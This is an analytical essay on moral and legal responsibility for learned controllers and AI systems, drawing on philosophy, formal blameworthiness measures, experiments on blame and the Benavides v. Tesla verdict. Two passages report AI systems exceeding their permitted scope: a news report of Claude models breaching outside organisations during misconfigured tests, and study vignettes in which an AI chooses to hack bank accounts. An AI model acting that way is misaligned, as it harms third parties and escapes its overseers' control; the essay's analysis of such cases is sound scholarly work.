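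If the engineers had trained and tested the controller as carefully as anyone could reasonably ask, and it had failed on a reading nobody could have foreseen, the case would be much closer to Stuck Button. Worker A would be responsible for ignoring the leak but not for the explosion. Nobody else would be responsible for the explosion either, unless the controller itself could be responsible.

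## The view that a controller can be accountable

Some writers think that a machine, such as the controller at the plant, can be accountable for an outcome. One argument is that correcting the controller may prevent the next accident. Another is based on applying formal conditions for responsibility to what the controller did, and these conditions include neither consciousness nor free will.

### Accountability as correction

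Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of philosophers, gave a forward-looking account of human responsibility in *Problems of Ethics* (1930). He held that only the future effects of punishment can justify it, so asking who is responsible for a wrong means asking whom to punish to prevent a recurrence. He answered that it is the person who would not have committed the act if they had had a different motive. A thief's ancestors may have helped to make him what he is, but nobody can tell how much they contributed, and they cannot be punished.

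Schlick's criterion contains a counterfactual much like the one in the parameter test, with a motive in place of θ. On his account, the test matters because it shows where a correction would work. A θ of 15 m would have prevented the collision at 15 m/s, so θ is something to correct, whether or not the controller deserves blame.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) argues that a machine can do good or evil, and so be a moral agent, without free will, mental states or responsibility. The paper calls such machines accountable because people can monitor, modify or remove them. To be an agent, a system must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). An observer sets a threshold on quantities such as speed, and the agent is morally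 good if all its actions respect that threshold and evil if any action violates it.

If the threshold for a car is an impact speed of zero, the braking car was good until it hit the barrier at 15 m/s, and then it was evil. A car that braked at once when a barrier fell 10 m in front of it would also count as evil, even though it could not have stopped in time. A threshold on how promptly the car brakes would avoid this result, so whether a car counts as good or evil depends heavily on what the observer chooses to measure.

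Preventing another crash is also a different aim from finding what would have prevented the first. With θ at 15 m, a car travelling at 16 m/s would still hit the next barrier at about 5.6 m/s. A θ of 100 m would prevent both collisions but make the car a hazard in traffic. In the false alarm, the controller needed repair even though the answer to the parameter test was no. And a car with a θ of 12 m that has never gone faster than 12 m/s needs the same correction as the one that crashed. The case for correcting a controller depends on what it will do in future, and a crash is only evidence of what it will do. This is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to show that the controller is accountable for the crash itself.

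### A worn brake pad

Suppose a car approaches a barrier at 12 m/s and its controller starts braking 12 m away. With a new brake pad, the car would slow at 7.5 m/s² and stop in time, but a worn pad has reduced the braking to 5 m/s², so the car hits the barrier at √(12² − 2 × 5 × 12) = √24, about 4.9 m/s. A mechanic can monitor the pad, replace it or throw it away, and a new one will prevent a recurrence. These facts can't be enough for accountability, because they are true of the pad and the pad isn't accountable for the crash.

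Schlick has an answer, because on his account punishment works by giving people motives, and a pad has none. But this seems to exclude the controller too. A driver who has paid a fine slows down partly because he expects another if he speeds. A controller with fixed parameters cannot be deterred in this way, and retraining changes it from outside, much as a mechanic changes the brakes. Reinforcement learning looks more like punishment, since it makes actions that scored badly less likely. But a low score works by changing the parameters, and the controller need not anticipate it.

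Floridi and Sanders could answer that the pad doesn't meet their criteria for an agent. It responds when the driver presses the pedal, but it does nothing unprompted and can't change the rule by which it responds. But the braking car's controller doesn't meet these criteria either, since it has one fixed rule and acts only on the observations it receives. For Floridi and Sanders, whether something is an agent depends on the level of description, and a passenger who saw only the car's movements might call it autonomous. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to them, argues from the designer's level that an agent controlled by an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. A network with frozen parameters is in effect such a table. A controller that kept learning on the road would have a better claim to be an agent.

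Adaptability also has little to do with the original reason for calling machines accountable, which was that people can correct them. An engineer can test a correction to a frozen controller and expect it to last, but a controller that keeps changing itself may undo the correction. Requiring adaptability, which excludes the pad, therefore favours the controllers that are hardest to correct reliably.

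A more promising reply appeals to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who devised the example of the sharks and the drowning child, hold that people are responsible for an action only if the process that produced it is responsive to reasons for acting differently, including some moral ones. A brake pad produces the same friction whatever is in front of the car, but a controller might brake earlier at higher speeds, and earlier for a child than for a cardboard box. It would then be responding to facts that are reasons for braking.

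The car that always brakes at 12 m does badly by this standard because its rule ignores speed. It would therefore not be accountable, because of the same defect that led to the crash. We also excuse people who cannot respond to reasons, so this result isn't absurd, but it means that passing the parameter test is not enough for accountability. Even a controller that did well might only be responding to facts that happen to be reasons, whereas Fischer and Ravizza expect responsible people to recognise them as reasons.

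One can also keep the forward-looking argument without the claim about agency. Brey (2014) recommends an ethics of artefacts and social structures instead of treating artefacts as moral agents. On this approach, a safety board could criticise and correct both the controller and the pad, but demand an explanation from people. This seems to me the natural conclusion of the forward-looking argument, because the argument shows which part to correct and leaves open who must answer for it.

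### Blameworthiness from probabilities and costs

On the backward-looking accounts, an agent's responsibility depends on what it could have expected its action to bring about. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) analyze moral responsibility in terms of actual causation, blameworthiness and intention. They define blameworthiness and intention mathematically, partly because they think AI agents will need some way to judge responsibility.

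Suppose an agent does a when it could have done a′. The degree of blameworthiness of a for a bad outcome, relative to a′, is

[P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′)] × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The difference in probability counts as 0 if a′ would have made the outcome more likely, and the extra cost counts as 0 if a′ has a lower cost. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. The formula includes cost because people don't usually blame Bob for failing to save Tom if he would have had to give up his own life to do it.

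As an example, suppose a controller detects an object in its lane that could be a barrier or an empty box. It has three options:

| Action | Probability of a harmful collision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.30 | 0 |
| Change lane | 0.10 | 1 |
| Brake hard | 0.02 | 6 |

The costs represent lost time and discomfort for the passengers. Let N be 10, and suppose the controller keeps going. Compared with changing lane, its degree of blameworthiness is (0.30 − 0.10) × (10 − 1)/10 = 0.18. Compared with braking hard, it is (0.30 − 0.02) × (10 − 6)/10 ≈ 0.11. The overall degree is therefore 0.18. Braking would have reduced the risk more, but the controller is less blameworthy for not braking because braking has a higher cost.

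With N at 100, the two results become about 0.20 and 0.26, and braking hard becomes the alternative that determines the degree. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the allowance for cost is somewhat subjective. For a car, choosing N means deciding how far passengers' comfort can excuse a risk to others, a moral decision that whoever applies the formula has to make.

The degree is the same whether or not the car then hits anything, because it depends only on probabilities before the action. Each outcome also has its own degree. In one of their examples, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth person's probability of dying falls to 0.2. If pulling the lever has no downside, an agent who doesn't pull it has a degree of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

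Under a separate test for intention, an agent intended an outcome, roughly, if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted it if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella. He therefore intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella, though he may be blameworthy for both deaths. Applying this test to a controller requires knowing what it values as well as what it expects.

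Suppose that, of the two workers who had to press buttons, worker A thinks worker B will press with a probability of 0.9. The chance of an explosion is then 1 if A keeps reading and 0.1 if A presses, so the formula gives A a degree of blameworthiness of 0.9, ignoring the small cost of pressing. The degree is the same in Stuck Button if A has equal confidence in the safety mechanism, so any moral difference between the two cases must have another source. If A is certain that B won't press, A's degree is 0, and if each is certain that the other won't, neither is blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice the same problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose degree would be close to 1, and then dividing the blame among them, but leave the method of division to further research.

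### Probabilities the agent should have had

An agent's own probabilities can be the wrong ones to use when judging its responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a drunk driver who thinks an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who prescribes a fatal drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In both cases they would judge the person by the probabilities that person should have had.

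Suppose the controller of the car in the table had been trained on few objects of this kind and estimated the probability of a harmful collision at 0.05 if it kept going. Changing lane would then look riskier, and its degree relative to braking hard would be only 0.03 × 0.4 ≈ 0.01. A properly trained controller would have estimated the probability at 0.30, which gives a degree of 0.18. An account that used only the controller's own estimates would reward a manufacturer for poor training.

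Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also judge an AI system by the standard it ought to meet. They apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula to changes in a decision-making policy, so the comparison resembles a parameter test with probabilities. In one of their arrangements, an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. If the AI makes a wrong decision without asking for help, and the person would have made the same mistake, Qi and colleagues still hold both the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for requesting help responsible. They argue that a reliable system should always consider whether human help could reduce the risk.

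But unlike the doctor, who could have read the warnings, the controller could not have chosen better training data. If it falls short of the standard, that may be better evidence about whether its engineers did their job than about what the controller deserves. The standard is still useful for comparing controllers, since 0.18 is worse than 0.01 regardless of who is to blame.

### When the outcome was certain

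Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives Jones a degree of 0 in Frankfurt's case if Black was certain to intervene successfully. They find this reasonable and add that real backups are never quite certain. Beckers disagrees. On his definition, an agent can be responsible for knowingly causing an outcome that was certain anyway, as in his firing squad example. If the controller in the false alarm case had known that the monitor would brake anyway, it would be responsible on his definition but have a degree of 0 on their measure.

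The definitions also have different purposes. Beckers considers responsibility weaker than blame, so his definition ignores costs and applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. He sets aside a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on a ship, and treats the responsibility of AI systems as one part of a wider discussion of accountability. A controller that met his conditions would be a candidate for blame, but it wouldn't follow that anyone should blame or punish it.

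Agents who do exactly the same thing can differ in how responsible they are. In one example, two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. One is known to be reliable, and the other almost never goes through with it. If the reliable assassin thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the other will shoot, his shot raises the probability of death from 0.1 to 1. If the hesitant assassin thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the reliable one will shoot, his shot raises it only from 0.9 to 1. The reliable assassin is therefore more responsible.

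Beckers's formal definition uses the agent's own probabilities, which creates a difficulty for the car with two learned brakes. If each controller had learned to expect the other brake to fail, neither would expect its own braking to prevent the collision. Under the definition, each would then be less responsible for the collision, though the car would be no safer. Using the probabilities the controllers should have had would avoid this problem but would again raise the question of who had failed to meet the standard.

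### What a trained network believes

Both definitions require a probability for the outcome under each available action, including the actions the controller did not take. Some controllers plan by simulating several manoeuvres and estimating the chance of a collision for each, and an engineer can record those estimates, but Kieto's network returns only throttle, brake and steering. Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning also estimate the total score that will follow each action, but this combines the probability of a loss with its size. An expected loss of 3 could be a 0.3 chance of losing 10 or a 0.03 chance of losing 100, and these give different degrees of blameworthiness.

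Without such numbers, one could try to infer beliefs from behaviour, as economists infer preferences from choices. The braking car began to brake 12 m from the barrier at 15 m/s. Perhaps it wanted to stop and believed its brakes could slow it at 15²/(2 × 12) ≈ 9.4 m/s². In that case it expected no collision, so its degree of blameworthiness is 0. Or perhaps it knew the true strength of its brakes and accepted an impact at 6.7 m/s. Then it knew it would crash and could have braked sooner, so its degree of blameworthiness is close to 1 if braking sooner had little downside.

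We cannot tell from the crash alone which interpretation is right, and the car's other behaviour counts against both. A car with a fixed belief about its brakes and a fixed goal would brake at different distances at different speeds, but this car always brakes at 12 m, whatever its speed. The rule θ = 12 explains everything it does, and describing it as having beliefs adds nothing to the explanation.

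Such descriptions are more useful for a controller whose behaviour is more flexible. Suppose a controller slows beside a parked van when a child could be hidden behind it, and keeps its speed when the view is clear. Describing the controller as expecting a child might help predict its behaviour in untested scenes. An engineer could also look for this expectation inside the network by training a simple model to predict from its internal activity whether someone could be hidden there. A correct prediction would show that the information is present, but not that the controller uses it. Changing the internal activity and checking whether the car slows would provide stronger evidence that it does. Even this test would not give the probability of a collision for each possible action, which the definitions require.

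### Whom people blame

People assign blame to AI systems in experiments. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a person and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

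In the first study, a user asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to hack accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI 80 on average for causing the losses and the user 42. For blame, the averages were 78 and 45. The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself, and the third, with another 160, swapped the roles of the person and the AI in two of the stories. The table gives the average ratings from the second and third studies.

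| Story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

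When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think of an AI as less free to refuse. When one party asked only for money, people mostly blamed whichever party chose the hacking, although they blamed a human more than an AI for that choice.

These ratings did not simply follow counterfactual influence. In the story where the human ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the human (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22). Yet they rated the human 20 points higher than the AI for causing the losses and 39 points higher for blame.

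The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway, and in the other it skipped the tests. The company's average rating for causing the losses was 78 in the first version and about 82 in the second, compared with 54 and 73 for the AI. Adding the company lowered the ratings for the user but barely changed those for the AI. People who hold an AI causally responsible may therefore also hold its developer responsible.

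The fifth study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool was rated 78 for causing the losses and the language model 69. This fuller description of the AI lowered the user's rating to 25, from 51 when the AI was described as a single system, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions.

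Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied a task closer to driving in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. Fifty people watched 16 simulated commutes in which a person and an AI shared control of a car on an 8 × 8 grid and failed to reach work on time. The person knew about road closures, and the AI knew which spots had heavy traffic. At some point the AI asked who should drive the rest of the way, and the person decided. Participants rated how responsible the person and the AI each were for the failure, from 0 to 100.

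The commutes in each pair looked the same except for a small difference in traffic, which determined whether the opposite decision would have led to an on-time arrival. People held the human 6.5 points more responsible on average when the opposite decision would have led to an on-time arrival, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so the experiment did not clearly establish an effect. One model combined this counterfactual with how expected the opposite decision was. Its predictions correlated with the average ratings of the human's responsibility at r = 0.83, compared with 0.38 for a model based only on how long the human had driven.

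The simpler model better predicted the AI's responsibility ratings. The time the AI spent driving correlated with those ratings at 0.96, and the counterfactual model at 0.64. This might mean that people judge a machine by its physical contribution and a person by the quality of their decisions. But only the human decided who would drive, so participants had no equivalent decision by the AI to judge. The AI's ratings also varied little between commutes. Participants differed from one another too. When Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted the ratings of the human separately for each participant, time spent driving was the best predictor for 21 of the 50, and the full counterfactual model for only 3.

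Such findings help predict how jurors and the public will react to an accident, which matters because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. They also show that people will rate an AI's blame on the same scale as a person's. They can't show that the AI ought to be accountable, and Carro and Lagnado call their aim descriptive, not prescriptive. If a user's responsibility rating halves when someone describes the AI in more detail, it would be unwise to treat the ratings as a measure of what the user deserves.

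A blame rating of 74 is also ambiguous. The participant might resent the AI, or might mean only that the AI was the part that went wrong, as a driver might blame a brake pad. To find out which, researchers could include a worn brake pad among the parties to be rated, and ask participants who should explain the failure, who should correct it and who should pay.

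## The view that accountability stays with people

Many philosophers and lawyers accept that a learned controller can cause a crash and need repair, but they think that only the people who train, sell and use it can be accountable for the crash.

People who hold the strongest version of this view accept everything the parameter test can establish: the braking car would have stopped with a θ of 15 m, and its late braking caused the collision. But they hold that accountability depends on what a party understands, whether it can answer for what it did and whether others can fairly punish it, and the 15 m result provides no information about any of these.

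### What a controller lacks

A driver who brakes late knows what a barrier is and that hitting one can kill a passenger. The braking car only compares a distance with 12 m. Kieto's network takes in far more information, but it learned to match an expert's actions, and it could do that without understanding why collisions are bad. Understanding is harder to rule out in a language model, which can explain why collisions are bad. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model understands what it writes.

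An accountable party must also be able to answer for its actions. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, says that when we judge a person responsible, we mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a proper target of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. An engineer can study Kieto's network and explain its steering, but the network can't explain anything. A language model can reply, but its reply is another output of the same parameters and may not describe what led to the action. People also give false accounts of their motives, but a person who apologises can try to behave differently. A model with fixed parameters is as likely as before to do the same thing in the same situation, unless someone changes its instructions.

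Sanctioning the car raises practical as well as moral difficulties. The car owns nothing, so its owner or manufacturer would have to pay any fine. Deleting its parameters would leave 9,999 other cars still braking at 12 m, and deleting every copy would extend the sanction to cars that had never crashed. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people harmed by robots will want someone to punish and may find nobody who deserves it.

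Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires responsiveness to reasons, which is one of two conditions for what they call guidance control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The other is that the mechanism behind the action must be the agent's own. Guidance control does not include the ability to do otherwise. The mechanism need only be moderately responsive, which means that it recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern and that, in at least some situation where there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, it would do otherwise for that reason.

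Fischer and Ravizza test for responsiveness by keeping the mechanism fixed and varying the reasons. The car fails this test because it brakes at 12 m whatever the reasons. The parameter test instead replaces the mechanism by setting θ to 15 m, and what the replacement would have done does not show what the original could respond to. This is probably the best reason to deny that passing the parameter test makes a controller accountable.

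The car is even further from owning its mechanism. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people make a mechanism their own as they grow up, by coming to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or resent them for it. Someone whose desires a neuroscientist implanted overnight has not done this, and neither has the car. Changing θ would not help, because braking at 15 m instead of 12 m would not give the car a view of itself.

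The defensible claim is that a controller is not made accountable by the fact that different parameters would have changed the outcome. Other facts about its parameters could still matter. If a large network understood what it was doing and saw itself as a fair target of resentment, those abilities would presumably depend on its parameters, much as ours depend on our brains. Some conditions for accountability also do not require a mind. A company has no mind in the ordinary sense, yet courts can fine it because legislatures have allowed companies to own property. Legislatures could do the same for controllers, but somebody would still have to provide the money.

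### Where the parameters came from

People who hold this view also point out that human choices produced the parameters. The braking car's θ is 12 m because people chose the demonstrations, the form of the rule and the training objective, and that value led to the collision because they let the car travel at 15 m/s. Changing any one of these choices could have prevented it.

| Choice | Alternative | What happens |
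|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Record drivers at 15 m/s who brake at 16, 17 and 18 m | θ is 17 m and the car stops |
| Form of the rule | Make braking distance proportional to the square of the speed, with the same demonstrations | The car brakes at 12 × (15/12)² = 18.75 m and stops |
| Objective | Add a very large penalty for collisions in simulated approaches at 15 m/s | θ is 15 m and the car stops |
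| Deployment | Limit the car to 13 m/s | The car needs 11.3 m and stops |

Each choice therefore passes the but-for test as clearly as θ does. The first three also affected the collision only through θ, so blaming θ is blaming the means by which those choices had their effect. The people who made those choices can explain themselves, pay compensation and choose differently next time.

But this argument isn't enough to support the view by itself. Genes, upbringing and friends shape a reckless driver's character, and we don't excuse the driver because of them. Having been shaped by others removes accountability only from something that fails the conditions on agency anyway. The history also identifies people who might meet those conditions, but they include almost anyone who could have changed the data, so narrowing the list requires facts about duties.

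### Removing a stage of training

With a real network, nobody can read the effect of each choice off an equation. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* offers a way to estimate it for whole stages of training, such as pretraining on general data or a later round of fine-tuning. The effect of a stage S on a model's performance with an input x is

effect of S = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K without S)

Here θ_K is the final parameters after K updates, and "θ_K without S" is the parameters the same process would have reached if it had skipped the updates in S. The function γ measures performance, such as the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A positive effect means that the stage improved performance.

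Retraining the model without S would give the answer directly but can be very expensive. The method instead estimates it from records of the original training:

1. Note how far each update in the stage moved the parameters.
2. Calculate how later updates would have shrunk or enlarged that difference. With one parameter and the simplest training method, each later update multiplies it by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h is the curvature of the training loss. The full method uses matrices and allows for momentum and weight decay, two common additions to training.
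3. Multiply the remaining difference by the slope of γ at the finished parameters, and add up the results for all the updates in the stage.

Suppose θ starts at 10 m and each update moves it halfway towards one driver's braking distance. The drivers braked at 12, 20 and 12 m, so θ goes to 11, then 15.5, then 13.75 m. Without the middle update, it would have gone to 11 and then 11.5 m. The middle update moved θ by 4.5 m, and the last update halved that effect to 2.25 m, which equals 13.75 − 11.5.

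At 15 m/s, raising θ from 11.5 m to 13.75 m lowers the impact speed from 7.2 m/s to 4.3 m/s, so the middle update reduced it by 2.9 m/s. The method's estimate is higher, at 1.73 × 2.25 ≈ 3.9 m/s. At 13.75 m, each extra metre lowers the impact speed by about 1.73 m/s, and the method assumes that this slope holds all the way back to 11.5 m, where it is less steep.

The researchers compared their estimates with the results of retraining models without a stage. For models trained in three stages, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.84 on photographs of faces, from 0.86 to 0.98 on online comments and from 0.74 to 0.98 on chest X-rays. They also proved a limit on the error, but this limit grows exponentially with the number of updates after the stage begins. The guarantee is therefore weakest for early stages, where a fault may have had the longest time to spread. The method also requires a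 record of the training run, and the computation it needs for very large models is still a problem.

These figures are for classifiers, and they may not carry over to driving, because a controller's errors also change its later inputs. Better estimates also wouldn't solve the problem of the two buttons. If a controller learned the same bad habit in each of two stages, removing either stage would leave the habit in place, so the true effect of each would be close to zero.

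Despite the paper's title, the method in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* can't make a stage of training accountable for anything. An investigator can use the scores to identify which stage to ask about, and must then find out who chose the data, what they knew and whether they tested the result. The paper similarly describes the scores as a tool for auditing.

### Tests that reached outside systems

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that AI models entered the systems of outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Several parties' choices probably pass the but-for test for such an incident. If the people who set up the test had closed off the outside network, the model could not have reached anyone else's systems. The break-in would presumably not have happened if the developer had trained the model to stop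 when a target looked real, or if someone had watched the test and halted it. It might also have failed if the outside organisation had fixed the weakness that let the model in.

The model's parameters also pass the counterfactual test, and the developer has good reason to change them. But the result is the same for the careless tester and the victim, so the test can't determine who is accountable. The tester had a duty to keep the evaluation contained, while the victim owed nothing to the people running it and had at most a duty to its own customers.

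These incidents prompted Burgess (2026) to propose a different way of tracing responsibility in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from the premise that no agent can make promises on behalf of another, and infers that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. On his account, a language model is responsible for responding to a prompt, the software that wraps it is responsible for acting on the response, and a tool is responsible for granting access. The owner has ultimate responsibility for the whole agent.

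Taken alone, the rule about accepting would make the outside organisation responsible for letting the model in, which is like blaming a householder with a weak lock for a burglary. Burgess qualifies the rule by saying that the agent must put right any harm it causes to third parties, though in practice its owner would have to do that.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argued in 2004 that with learning machines there may be no person to hold accountable. He begins with the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine makes this possible by specifying what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes over control, and responsibility, from the manufacturer. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

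A machine that learns while it operates has no such fixed specification. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop.

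Matthias thinks mistakes of this kind are unavoidable because a machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly. Its errors are part of how it works and need not be anyone's fault. He also thinks people can't inspect what a neural network has learned, can't supervise a machine that is faster or better informed than they are, and won't give such machines up. He concludes that blaming the manufacturer or operator would often be unjust, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He attributes the errors to the machine but doesn't claim that it is responsible for them.

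Matthias's responsibility gap comes from ignorance and lack of control, whereas Jiang and Naumov's can arise even when every agent understands the situation perfectly.

### Replies to the gap

The most direct reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without predicting each instance of it. A dog's owner doesn't know whom the dog will bite, but is responsible for letting a dangerous dog run loose. The lift's manufacturer could have foreseen that a lift learning by trial and error would sometimes strand someone, and could have set a maximum waiting time. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter. If the sale was wrong because people might get stranded, though, it is hard to see why the manufacturer wouldn't also be responsible when someone is stranded.

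His argument also applies less well to controllers that stop learning before release. Kieto's network and the braking car have fixed parameters, so engineers can test the same controller that customers will use. They may still miss a fault, since no test covers every road, but a manufacturer that never tested the car at 15 m/s can't claim that the controller changed after release.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control to this problem in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions for people to remain in control of a machine. The machine must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and at least one of those people must understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Engineers can therefore have control without choosing each action. The braking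 car fails the first condition because the people using it want it to stop short of barriers at every speed. A company can use these conditions to work out what it should have built, but if nobody met them, it isn't obvious who is responsible for the crash.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that a gap exists, arguing that responsibility takes several forms and that a party who isn't responsible in one sense may still be responsible in another. This seems right for most of what people want after an accident, such as an explanation and a repair, but it doesn't help someone who wants to blame a person when everybody took reasonable care. Matthias's own example of a technician who loses a rover in a Martian sandstorm suggests that there can be nobody to blame even without learning machines, and that society then shares the loss.

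In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon, and that armies should therefore not use such weapons. Matthias thinks we can't realistically avoid using learning machines. But deploying one is still a choice, and people who profit from a risk they can't control could reasonably be made to pay for the harm that results.

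Burgess would fill part of the gap by holding the machine itself responsible. He thinks that as agents combine parts from more suppliers, tracing a decision back to a particular person may become as impractical as explaining someone's conduct by their culture. He suggests that society might first treat an agent as an artefact, later as a minor and eventually as a responsible individual. But if the right person is hard to find, that is a reason to name someone in advance, such as the owner, as Burgess's own rule about owners already does. The difficulty doesn't show that the agent has become able to answer for its decisions or pay compensation.

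### The human share of a decision

Some cases leave a person in the loop, such as a driver who receives a warning and ignores it. Douer and Meyer introduce the problem with the Swiss bank UBS, whose chief executive resigned after a rogue trader lost over $2 billion and an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own systems. Their score for repeated tasks can't be applied to one event, so they propose another:

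human share = D(c, s) / [D(c, s) + D(c, h)]

Here s is the probability that the threat is real given only the system's information, h is the probability given only what the person observed, and c is the probability given both. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are, equal to 0 when they are identical. The closer c is to h, the higher the human share.

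In their example, one event in five is a real threat. The system flags 69% of real threats and 7% of harmless events, and it flags this one, which puts the probability of a threat at 0.72. The person's own observation strongly suggests that the event is harmless and gives a probability of 0.01. Someone who combines the two correctly gets 0.08. The distances are 0.58 from the system's judgement and 0.16 from the person's, so

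human share = 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16) ≈ 0.78

Douer and Meyer report 79%, presumably because they rounded at the end. The person ignores the alarm, and the threat turns out to be real.

A separate score measures how reasonable the decision was. With 10 points for a correct decision, −10 for reacting to a harmless event and −20 for missing a real threat, the expected value is −8.4 for reacting to the alarm and 7.6 for ignoring it. Ignoring it was therefore fully reasonable, although it went wrong. The person supplied most of the information behind the decision but doesn't deserve blame, so it would be a mistake to treat the 79% as a share of guilt.

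The measures can also assign too little responsibility to a person who is at fault. A driver who is looking at his phone gathers no information of his own, so the combined judgement is the same as the system's and his share is 0. The reasonableness score doesn't reflect his fault either, because it is based only on the information he had when he acted, and his fault was not having looked. The measures cover only what each party contributed to a judgement, so they can't show who ought to have contributed more.

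### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to judge such a driver. In 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed in the Florida Keys, killing a woman and injuring her boyfriend. The driver, McGee, admitted that he had looked down to reach for his phone. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), Judge Beth Bloom held that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

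In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) allowed an expert for the plaintiffs to put three counterfactuals to the jury:

- Tesla could have locked drivers out of Autopilot for a week after repeated warnings. McGee had already lost the use of it once on that drive, and he typically restored it within about two and a half minutes. With a longer lockout, he would either have paid more attention or have been driving without it.
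- Tesla could have made Autopilot unavailable on roads it was not designed for, including this one, which had cross traffic and no central divider.
- The car detected obstacles ahead, and a warning or automatic braking would probably have prevented the crash.

Tesla replied that nobody could know what McGee would have done, and that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The court held that the expert's reasoning was reliable enough for a jury to hear and that certainty was not necessary. It did not decide whether he was right. The plaintiffs also didn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, because the test under Florida law is what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product.

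The first two counterfactuals concern decisions about who may use Autopilot and where, and changing those decisions would not have required retraining. Tesla has since adopted a one-week suspension.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, leaving none for Autopilot (Hanson Bridgett, 2025). The percentages are a judgement about how to divide the fault between a person and a company. They don't measure counterfactual influence, since the crash could have depended entirely on McGee's inattention and also entirely on Tesla's design.

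Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reports a verdict of $329 million, with $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owes 33% of the compensation, or about $43 million, and all of the punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. McGee was not a defendant.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that Tesla had presented no new arguments that justified doing so (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs responded in September, and in November Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The percentages and the sum could therefore still change.

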